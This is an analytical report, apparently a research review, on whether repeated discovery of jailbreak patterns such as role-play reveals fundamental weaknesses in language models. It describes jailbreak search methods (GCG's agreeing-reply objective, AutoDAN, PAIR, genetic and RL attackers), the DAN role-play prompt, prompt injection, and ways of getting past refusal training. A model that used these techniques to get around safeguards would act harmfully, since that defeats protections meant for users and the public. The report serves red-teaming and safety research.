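# Does independent rediscovery of a model vulnerability show that it is fundamental?

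## Jailbreaks, how they are found, and what rediscovery is said to show

Companies that offer chatbots train the underlying language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse. People trade jailbreaks online, and researchers have written programs that search for them automatically. These searches often end at the same general pattern, and people may take this as evidence that the pattern exposes something fundamental about the models.

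Role-play is a good example. The attacker asks the model to answer as a character or as part of a story, and the model gives an answer it would have refused to give if asked plainly. Internet users found this early. One of the three most popular prompts on a sharing site casts the model as a character in a story, and *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 99% success rate for it on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that started from no known jailbreak and built its prompts piece by piece from calculations on the model under attack (the target model). Some of these prompts set the request in an imaginary city of the future, and Zhu and colleagues labelled them "Roleplay". In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model, a language model that writes attacks on a target. One of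 its successful prompts presented the request as material for a spy thriller.

The target models may have a real weakness. If safety training covered mostly plain requests and very little fiction, any competent search would eventually find the gap. Another possible explanation is that the searches drew on a common source, since role-play prompts were all over the internet, language models learn from the internet, and a language model was involved in two of the three discoveries. Both explanations could be partly true.

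Published work contains versions of each. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that jailbreaks which work on several models "exploit shared weaknesses rather than isolated implementation details". In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) developed attacks against two OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded 40 to 45% of the time on three models from other developers, which the paper attributes to "universal weaknesses in instruction-following", but only 8.5% of the time on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. On the other side, *There are Levels to It* (2025) observes that automated methods draw heavily on jailbreaking strategies that people already knew, such as role-play.

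### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until these predictions fit an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a good deal of this internet text is objectionable. A pretrained model will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one.

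Further training turns this predictor into an assistant, usually by two methods that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) outline in *GPT-Red*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written demonstrations of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, some of them to malicious requests, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as a refusal. This gives the model a tendency to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples, but does not remove its dangerous knowledge. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusals from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, and the models kept their general abilities.

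In a prompt injection, which is a different attack, someone plants text in a model's input, often in a web page or the output of a software tool, and the model wrongly obeys it as an instruction. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one stream of tokens. Developers therefore train models to rank their sources, so that an instruction in a web page should not override the user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user. Wallace and colleagues also classify a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as prompt injection. The same search methods work for both attacks.

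### How the searches work

Nasr and colleagues describe nearly all of these methods as the same loop of proposing candidate prompts, scoring them, selecting the best, and updating how new ones are proposed. The methods differ in where the loop starts, what feedback it uses, and what earns a high score.

**Human trial and error** starts from what the person already knows, which usually includes other people's jailbreaks. The person uses the target's replies as feedback and aims only to get an answer. This remains very effective. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and on the subset of scenarios where they compared methods, the participants collectively broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%. People have also found jailbreaks that, according to Panfilov and colleagues, do not emerge naturally from automated methods, such as putting the request in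 the past tense and spreading it over several turns.

**Gradient search** needs the target's weights. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It leaves the harmful request alone and appends a suffix of placeholder tokens, typically twenty. The program then tries to minimise

L = −log p(y | x)

where x is the whole prompt including the suffix, and y is the beginning of a reply that agrees to help and restates the request. The bet is that a model which has started to agree will carry on. At each step the program uses the gradient, a measure of how L responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which token swaps would lower L the most. It draws a random batch of promising swaps, runs the model on each to get the exact value, and keeps the best. With the usual 500 steps and 512 candidates a step, that comes to about a quarter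 of a million runs of the model for one short suffix.

The suffixes look like gibberish, so plain GCG does not rediscover anything a person would recognise as role-play. But Zou and colleagues took the idea for its objective, getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing, from manual jailbreaking, where users had told models to do this.

Zhu and colleagues made the method produce readable text. Their program writes the suffix from left to right and scores each candidate token t roughly as

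w · log p(y | prompt so far, t) + log p(t | prompt so far)

with the weight w set to 100. The left-hand term rewards an agreeing reply. The right-hand term rewards tokens that the target itself would predict at that point, and this is what makes the suffix fluent. It works almost too well: the suffixes made on Vicuna were more predictable than the typical prompt from a real user. So the search had no seed, meaning no existing jailbreak or template to start from, but it did have a search prior, a leaning towards some proposals before it had learned anything about what the target refuses. That leaning came from the target's own training text, which presumably contains plenty of fiction.

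**Genetic search** works on whole prompts. One well-known program, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, is also named AutoDAN. It starts with a human-written jailbreak, makes many variants, and scores each by how likely the model is to give an agreeing reply. It keeps the best variants unchanged and produces the rest of the next generation by swapping passages between good prompts and randomly rewording them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran it for 100 steps with 256 prompts at a time, keeping the top 12 each round. According to Chu and colleagues, methods like this typically need human-written seeds because the space of possible prompts is otherwise too large. They also noticed that programs seeded with human jailbreaks tended to succeed and fail on the same models as the human jailbreaks did. A role-play jailbreak produced from a role-play seed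 inherits its technique from that seed, so it is not an independent rediscovery.

**An attacker model that revises its prompts** needs only the target's replies. In PAIR, a widely used method from 2023, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model grades the answer. The prompt, answer and grade go back into the attacker's context, and it writes a better prompt. Its weights never change. Chu and colleagues classify PAIR as needing no initial jailbreak seeds. That seems too generous for judging whether a rediscovery is independent, because examples in an attacker's instructions are as much seeds as the prompts in a starting population. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers of this type work from instructions containing examples chosen by humans, and role-play is among the strategies these attackers reproduce.

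**Reinforcement learning of an attacker model** changes the attacker's weights. The attacker writes prompts, receives a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar prompts. It normally starts as an ordinary language model that retains what it learned in pretraining. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with an instruction-tuned model as the attacker, practice inputs written by another language model, and a reward from a language-model judge. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a far larger example. It can query its target repeatedly before submitting an attack, often seeing the target's full output and token probabilities, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. The targets are trained at the same time to resist, so attacks that used to succeed stop working.

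Without that pressure, an attacker may come to repeat a few kinds of attack. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained alone received 1,000 different seed prompts. Its attacks were varied at first but narrowed to a few dominant themes, such as disinformation campaigns. An attacker trained alongside its target produced attacks that stayed much more varied. A trained attacker can therefore repeat itself because of its training as well as because of the target.

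### What an attack success rate measures

Most claims in this field rest on an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. What counts as one attempt varies. Nguyen and colleagues give a common version, in which the program may collect up to K replies to each harmful request and scores the request as a success if the judge passes any of them:

attack success rate = requests with at least one passing reply ÷ all requests

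An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 90 this is about 60%, even though each try still has only a 1% chance. Real searches use the results of earlier tries, so the formula is only an illustration, but the effect is real. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional-scenario attack with one that rewords the request. Rewording led by 32 percentage points on Vicuna under the original settings. When they limited both attacks to five replies, which also meant running fewer rewording searches, rewording trailed by 50 points.

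The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest judge checks for stock refusal phrases and counts a reply without them as a success. Under this judge, translating requests into languages with little training data worked in 96.0% of cases. Under a language-model judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, it worked in 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into English. Whether the fictional-scenario attack works at all also depends on the judge. Its success rate was 37.3% under the language-model judge and zero on all three targets under a trained classifier.

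Phrase matching is sometimes more accurate than this. Zhu and colleagues checked it against 600 hand-labelled replies and found that it overstated success by 9 to 15%. But an automated search optimises for whatever its judge scores highly, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Two searches that use the same faulty judge could both find a pattern that mostly exploits the judge's errors.

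*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes some benchmark questions as not really harmful, citing the political questions used by Chu and colleagues as an example. The baseline in *JailbreakRadar* also suggests this, since Llama 3 "failed" on 39% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all. Another problem is that a jailbreak posted on a forum comes with no count of the failed attempts before it.

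Jailbreak success rates also go out of date. The story prompt that succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 scored zero on Llama 3. Gautam and colleagues started their search from nine known techniques, including role-play. Against four mid-tier models, role-play and two of the others produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques stalled at 1 to 2%, and nearly all the eventual successes came from two different ideas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest of four leading models. It reported no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result shows only what one set of tests could find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities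 in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

Someone who hears that three separate searches all found role-play therefore has several things to settle, and the order matters because each answer limits what the later ones can show:

1. What is the claim? Which pattern, on which models, and fundamental to what?
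2. Did the discoveries draw on a common source, such as a seed, a published jailbreak or the same judge?
3. How often would searches with these habits agree anyway, if the supposed weakness did not exist?
4. Did they start far enough apart for their agreement to count as convergence, in the sense that biologists give the word?
5. Does the pattern work through the same mechanism inside each model?
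6. Does it work on models with unrelated ancestry, and does it survive retraining?
7. Given how far the discoveries depended on one another, how much should they change anyone's mind?

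## Stating the claim: which vulnerability, and fundamental to what

Two jailbreaks can be the same in their exact words, their pattern, the mechanism by which they work inside the model, or the cause in training that left the model open to them. The three role-play discoveries described above shared only a pattern. Calling the weakness fundamental is a claim about mechanism or cause, and a shared pattern does not establish either.

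### Four levels of sameness

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, a mild request that both models refused. GPT-4 answered when they also told it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Claude answered when they wrote the request in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

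The two prompts share almost no words, and their patterns differ too. The cheerful phrase dictates how the reply begins, while Base64 hides the request. Whether they share a mechanism is harder to judge. On GPT-4, Base64 worked for 34% of test requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, but for only 9% when just the request was. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of a reply influences whether the model goes on to refuse, which the cheerful phrase also exploits. The two patterns may therefore partly share a mechanism. But they attribute the patterns to different causes in training. The cheerful phrase exploits a conflict between the model's goals, and Base64 exploits a gap in what safety training covered.

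Agreement on a pattern can also mislead. Wei and colleagues tried two popular role-play prompts from the same sharing site on GPT-4. One worked for 75% of requests and the other for none, so whether role-play works on GPT-4 depends on the prompt. The same prompt can also have different effects on different models. GPT-4 answered the Base64 version of the stop-sign request in detail, while GPT-3.5 replied that it could not understand it.

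### How broad categories create agreement

Researchers usually compare attacks by sorting them into categories, and if the categories are wide enough, almost any two searches will agree. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that screen for misuse of language models, sorts 13 techniques into three categories. The obfuscation category includes both the gibberish suffixes produced by gradient searches such as GCG and requests translated into languages with little training data. By that scheme, someone who runs GCG and someone who translates a request into Zulu have found the same thing. A later section includes a calculation of how often this would happen by chance.

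More categories do not necessarily help. *AutoAdv* (2025) has 28, but a program assigns them by searching successful prompts for keywords. The word "study" triggers both "educational framing" and "research context", and "analysis" triggers both "research context" and "technical analysis". Attacker models that write in a formal style would appear to converge on all three categories.

Chu and colleagues sort jailbreaks mainly by how the prompt was produced rather than by its pattern. A role-play jailbreak from a forum is "human-based" and one from a genetic search is "heuristic-based", so the scheme would hide a real rediscovery by putting the two in different categories. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons (2026) sorts attacks by "mechanism", meaning how the prompt manipulates the model, so its categories are closer to patterns than to anything inside the model. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue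 of prompt-injection techniques, compares the MLCommons scheme with its own. It splits the category "wrappers and schemas" into three techniques and leaves out the entry for prompt optimisation because that is a search method.

Most jailbreaks also combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the method behind FAR.AI's tests, calls a single technique a primitive, a combination a composite, and a composite with all its details filled in a variant. Two teams that both report role-play may share only that primitive. MLCommons assigns each prompt to one category, which makes the counts reproducible but leaves out the other techniques in the prompt.

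It also matters whether the categories existed before anyone saw the attacks. The table adds two schemes, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025).

| Taxonomy | Categories | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* | 5 | Linguistic theory, from spelling up to context |
| Chu and colleagues | 6 | 17 attacks already collected |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | 7 families, in three levels | Earlier taxonomies, adjusted after an attack contest |
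| *AutoAdv* | 28 | A list fixed before the attacks ran |
| *BELLS-O* | 3, covering 13 techniques | Patterns known from earlier benchmarks |
| MLCommons | 8, in 4 families, with 17 subdivisions | Earlier attacks, but fixed before the choice of attacks for its current benchmark |

Someone who defines categories after reading the attacks can unintentionally base one on whatever the attacks happen to share. This is fine for describing a collection but poor for testing whether separate searches converged. A fairer test would fix the categories in advance and have people label the prompts without knowing which search produced each one.

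### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call a weakness fundamental may mean that it is widespread, that it comes from how developers train or build models, or that it is hard to fix. A weakness often has some of these properties without the others.

Besides GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the story prompt from the sharing site worked at least 88% of the time on models from three other developers, including DeepSeek-V3, the newest model that Chu and colleagues tested. It failed on the Llama 3 models, and they suggest this was because those models had learned to detect such fixed prompts. So at least one developer seems to have found a defense against a prompt that still worked on other developers' models.

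Fixing one pattern of attack can leave the wider problem in place, as it did with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But for each of their 32 test requests, at least one other attack succeeded. The Base64 attack failed on GPT-3.5, yet Wei and colleagues traced it to the ordinary way of training models and expected more vulnerabilities of this kind as models became more capable.

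An average across models can make a vulnerability look more widespread than it is. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found role-play and template attacks among the most effective. But across all attacks, the rate of unsafe replies rose only from 11.1% to 18.7%, and three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The researchers withheld the results for each type of attack on each model, so the high average for role-play could come from all eight models or from a few weak ones.

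A weakness is also fundamental only relative to what we hold fixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses "fundamental limit" for a limit that applies to every training algorithm, given a particular base model and reward. Such a limit might disappear with a different base model.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways for safety training to fail.

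One is **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. An instruction to open a reply with a cheerful phrase is harmless, so the model's training favours obeying it. After that phrase, a refusal would be very unusual in the pretraining text, which would explain why GCG can succeed by targeting an agreeing opening.

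The other is **mismatched generalisation**. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model picks up Base64 from the internet and learns to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no requests in Base64, so it can follow harmful requests in Base64 that it would refuse in plain English.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and labelled the replies by hand. On GPT-4, the agreeing phrase worked for 7 of 32 requests (22%), while a neutral greeting in its place worked for 2 (6%). Rules that forbade the usual wording of refusals worked for 8 (25%), and the same rules reversed worked for none. The combined attacks were much stronger. The best one succeeded on 94% of requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, and did about as well on 317 new requests.

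These comparisons show that the particular instructions matter, but not whether they work through competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Safety training may have contained few examples of a refusal that follows an agreeing phrase, in which case the phrase exploits another gap in coverage. Role-play is ambiguous in the same way. Wei and colleagues classify the popular role-play prompts under competing objectives because they rely on detailed instructions. But if the prompts work because safety training included too little fiction, they belong under mismatched generalisation.

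The paper presents both causes as hypotheses and says that, without access to the companies' models, it could confirm them only indirectly. Later work is not always as cautious. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) presents the two failures as the source of jailbreaks without mentioning that they are hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis", and adds categories for poor robustness and for mixed cases. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. Success with a combined attack would fit competing objectives about as well, since each technique might weaken the refusal a little.

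Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what the training rewards, and new abilities create new gaps. But they thought a different training method might help, such as bringing human values into pretraining. Their claim is therefore about one way of training models, and leaves open whether language models trained differently would share the weakness.

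### The proof that rare behaviour can be elicited

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a more general claim and proved it under stated assumptions. They treat a model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is how much the bad part counts before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make it tiny. A prompt s then changes the odds of the bad part against the good part, by Bayes' rule, to

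α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that is much more typical of the bad part raises these odds. Suppose each added sentence raises their logarithm by at least β on average. Then the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a long enough prompt overcomes any α above zero. To state the result, Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), and assume that the bad part's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

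(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The required prompt can be very short. The paper's experiments on Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 5, the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and four sentences are enough to make the odds even. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. A protective instruction placed before the user's text lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. Sampling n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences.

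Splitting the model into two parts is a harmless assumption, because any distribution can be written as a mixture. The other assumptions are more demanding. The two parts must remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and the bad part must behave badly after every possible prompt. Nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. They tested "agreeableness" and anti-immigration views, not more harmful behaviours such as giving instructions for a crime.

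The theorem also does not rule out all defences. It concerns a model with fixed weights and no limit on prompt length, so it does not cover a separate output filter, and the paper mentions that capping prompt length could help. More importantly for rediscovery, the theorem shows only that some prompt will elicit the bad behaviour. The prompts in the proof are passages of that behaviour, and the proof gives no reason to expect separate searches to arrive at role-play, so it is little evidence for the theorem if they do.

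### Later theories

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives limits on AI security from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any proof checker misses some truths. This result is also very general and does not single out a pattern.

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study an attacker model that writes N prompts and keeps the best. They prove that the gap between this attack and the best possible one is at most D/(N − 1), where D measures how far the ideal attacker's prompts are from what the attacker model would write anyway. The bound is tighter when good attacks are close to what the attacker model already tends to write. So if several attackers tend to write similar prompts, they may well find the same attacks early, even when the target has many other weaknesses.

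Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, come closer to a structural cause. A model turns its input into lists of numbers, which can be varied gradually. Chen and colleagues look for small changes to these numbers that push the model from refusing towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful. Ideally no such changes would exist, because refusal would depend only on the harmful meaning. The researchers trace the changes to particular components of the network, and prove that completely removing the model's sensitivity to them can conflict with useful behaviour on harmless requests. This is because the same components also handle harmless requests and, under the paper's smoothness assumptions, their exact behaviour in one region determines their behaviour everywhere.

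The word "exactly" matters because the theorem does not rule out making the weakness very small. The experiments tested five attack methods on five open models, and the shifts from refusal to answer looked broadly similar. However, Chen and colleagues defined the relevant direction separately for each pair of prompts, so this similarity does not show that the five methods exploit the same direction inside a model. Comparing mechanisms properly requires other kinds of evidence from model internals, which this report covers later.

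### A claim that could turn out false

"Role-play exposes a fundamental weakness" is too vague to test. A better version names the pattern, the models and the expected result, for example:

> Putting a refused request inside a fictional story raises the share of requests answered by at least 20 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model replies once per request, and the judge counts a request as answered only if the reply provides the harmful help. Adding an unrelated story of the same length raises the share by less than 5 points.

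The numbers are illustrative, but anyone running the test should choose them in advance. If the result held, it would show that the pattern affects three models from three developers, but not yet why.

The two explanations from Wei and colleagues predict different results from retraining. If safety training contained too little fiction, then adding varied examples of harmful stories to refuse and harmless stories to write should stop new harmful stories from working, without making the model refuse more harmless ones. If the objectives compete, the model should refuse more harmful stories only as it also refuses more harmless ones. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless test request inside the role-play prompts. This fits competing objectives, but it would also happen if Anthropic had trained the model on harmful role-play without enough harmless examples.

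## Checking whether the discoveries had a common source

Once the claim names a pattern and a set of models, and two searches have found that pattern, the next step is to check what the searches had in common before either was run on the target. A common source is anything both searches drew on that could explain why they found the same pattern. The weakness can still be real if there was a common source, since a jailbreak copied from a forum still exposes something about any new model it works on. But if the second search got the pattern from the same place as the first, its success is no longer evidence that the target's weaknesses led it to that pattern.

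The table lists the places to look, starting with the easiest to check.

| Possible common source | Record to ask for | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | The full list of seeds, and the parent of every later prompt | A successful prompt descends from a seed with the same pattern |
| Examples in the attacker's instructions | The complete instructions | An example already uses the pattern |
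| Papers and web pages | A log of every text the system retrieved | The system retrieved a description of the pattern before proposing it |
| Attacker model and its training data | The base model, the date its data ends, its tuning data, and prompts it writes before any training on the target | Both attackers come from one base model, or already favour the pattern |
| Objective | The exact quantity each search maximised | Both searches reward the same kind of reply |
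| Benchmark and judge | The requests, the judge's instructions and the failed attempts | The agreement disappears with other requests or another judge |

### Starting prompts

Copying between people is easy to trace. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and sorted similar ones into 131 groups. Most groups were tiny, but the eleven largest had each spread, on average, to seven sources and 24 user accounts over 208 days.

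One of these groups contains the original DAN prompt (short for "do anything now") and its close variants. DAN tells ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules. Shen and colleagues first saw it on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants turned up on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompts typically reached websites 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. One Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and carried them over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard. Counting each post or each target model as a separate discovery would greatly overstate the number of discoveries.

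There were probably far fewer than 131 independent discoveries too. Edit distance detects copied wording but not copied ideas, so someone who read DAN and wrote a version in their own words could end up in a different group. This seems to have happened, because four of the eleven large groups have "dan" among their ten most characteristic words.

People could also arrive at role-play without seeing a jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. Role-play was already a normal way to use a chatbot, so two users might both have drawn on it without seeing each other's jailbreaks. The lack of a public record of copying also does not prove that nobody copied. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

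Genetic programs explicitly inherit patterns from their seed prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) named theirs AutoDAN because it automatically generates prompts like DAN. It uses a language model to reword a human-written seed, first to create the initial population and later to mutate it. Liu and colleagues wanted the population to stay close to the seed because the seed was already known to work.

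Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) began *GPTFUZZER* with jailbreak templates from the internet. Their program alters a template, tries it on the target, and keeps it as a seed for later rounds if it succeeds. They accepted only seeds that describe a scenario and then leave a blank for the harmful question, and they condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into a single message. A search that starts this way is likely to find scenarios. Yu and colleagues also noticed that a common rule for choosing the next seed can keep favouring an early success until its variants dominate the pool, and they designed a different rule to prevent this.

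Their program succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when all of its seed prompts had failed, so the search does more than repeat prompts that already work. This does not show independent discovery, because the program can still take the idea of role-play from a seed prompt that failed. A better test would be to start the program from seeds with a different pattern, such as requests written as computer code, and check whether it still produced role-play prompts.

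### Examples and papers

Examples in an attacker model's instructions are also seeds. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used two attackers from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which seems useful for testing independence. The targets were AI agents that can edit files and run commands. The attackers produced 117 confirmed explanations of why an attack works, in eight families, and a core of these recurred across agents.

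However, for attacks planted in outside content, every method in the comparison received examples from the same collection. The attackers also worked on the same benchmark tasks, with the same judges. Each attacker model worked with only one of the two agent programs, Claude Code or Codex, so a weakness found with only one program could be due to either the attacker or the agent. The shared core is better evidence because it turned up even when both the attacker and the agent changed. One would still need to check how much of it was already in the examples before counting it as convergence.

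Some systems can read the research literature. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with one part that proposes new kinds of attack and another that uses them. The full library of attacks succeeded on 82% of test requests against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 75% for the four human-made attacks it began with alone and 78% for the program's additions alone. Zhou and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that the proposer can "independently discover effective strategies".

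It matters what the proposer had read. The proposer starts with the papers behind the attacks already in the library, then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for recent work on jailbreaking. It scores each paper for novelty and reported success, and either implements the attack or combines ideas from several papers. It added eight attacks this way. One puts the request in the past tense. This is a published attack, and according to Panfilov and colleagues, automated methods do not naturally come up with the pattern. Others come from published work too. Leaving the four original attacks out of the final test does not change what the proposer had read.

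The attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references, which Zhou and colleagues describe as novel, are more likely to be real discoveries. They may still be combinations of published ideas, and the retrieval log would help to show whether they are. A stronger check would be to hide every paper about one pattern from the proposer and see whether it still proposed that pattern.

The program is still just as good at keeping a set of tests up to date, which is its purpose, but its output should not count as independent rediscovery of attacks that were described in its input.

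### A search with no seeds

The gradient-based AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues is unrelated to the genetic method of the same name. It uses no seeds, examples or papers, so it passes the first three checks in the table. Of the early programs, it has the strongest claim to have rediscovered role-play.

The program looks for a prompt that is readable and gets the target to reply in agreement. It starts each new position in the prompt with a random token. Like GCG, it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then runs the target on each to get exact scores, but it also considers readability at both steps. It then picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring those with high scores. It repeats these steps until the same token has scored highest twice, then moves to the next position.

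The target's refusals influence the prompt mainly at points where the sentence could continue in several ways. Many words would read naturally there and their probabilities are close together, so the jailbreak objective determines which one is chosen. Readability determines the choice when grammar allows only one continuation, such as the ending of a half-written word.

Zhu and colleagues show five kinds of prompt that the program wrote against Vicuna 7B. Three move the request to an unusual setting: an imaginary city, a conversation in Korean or a piece of Python code. The other two give detailed instructions about format or quotation. The formatting example also asks for a story, and the quotation example mentions a fictional setting, so fiction is more common in these examples than their labels indicate. But the examples were selected, and without counts we can't tell how often the program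 used fiction.

**The language model.** Vicuna supplies the readability score, so the fiction could simply be text that Vicuna assigns high probability to after a request. To test this, someone could switch off the jailbreak objective, generate a few hundred continuations and count how many mention fiction. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on single tokens. The top candidates hardly ever helped the jailbreak when ranked by readability alone, and they were nearly unreadable when ranked by the jailbreak objective alone. The program therefore needs both objectives, but this result doesn't show which one introduced the fiction.

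Zhu and colleagues took their jailbreak objective from GCG, and the genetic AutoDAN uses it too, so the three programs did not arrive separately at what to look for. The choice of objective can also affect the content of the prompts. When Zhu and colleagues translated the desired reply into French, the program's prompts changed accordingly. In another variation, they began the prompt by telling the model to act as a character called Niccolo, and the program went on to address Niccolo. The name is also a keyword in one of the large groups of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. This shows how easily a fragment of a known jailbreak can steer a search, though the name played no part in the runs that started from nothing.

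Zhu and colleagues sorted the prompts using the two causes proposed by Wei and colleagues, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They already knew what human jailbreaks looked like. They also put role-play under mismatched generalisation, whereas Wei and colleagues had put the popular role-play prompts under competing objectives. The prompts' fit with this scheme is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, although the prompts may well resemble human ones.

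According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, developers made Vicuna by fine-tuning a LLaMA model (2023) on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. They first removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) treats ShareGPT as a likely place to find jailbreaks because the site encouraged users to share their "wildest" conversations. But when its researchers read a sample of conversations from ShareGPT and two hacking events, most were not jailbreak attempts.

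Vicuna's tuning data may include some jailbreaks, but probably not many. Even a small number could matter, because the program uses Vicuna to predict what text naturally follows a harmful request, and jailbreaks are among the few places where a long continuation follows such a request. But developers often train a chatbot to predict only the assistant's side of a conversation. If Vicuna's developers did that, the users' jailbreaks would have had less direct influence on its predictions. Someone with the tuning data could search it for the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, and for looser versions of the same patterns.

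Dates can sometimes rule this route out. A model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 cannot have learned ChatGPT jailbreaks from that data, although the data will still include many stories.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the program on Guanaco and Pythia, but the examples they sorted into strategies came from Vicuna. Pythia would be a poor second case because the program had little refusal to overcome. Pythia complied with 84% of test requests without an attack and about 96% with one, while Vicuna went from 4% to 88%. Pythia could still be useful as a baseline. If the program wrote fiction about as often when attacking Pythia as when attacking Vicuna, the fiction would probably come from ordinary language habits and not from Vicuna's refusals.

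The result is real but limited. The program arrived at fictional framing without being given a jailbreak, whereas the genetic AutoDAN and GPTFUZZER were both given one. But it used a language model that had been trained on many stories and may have been trained on some jailbreaks as well.

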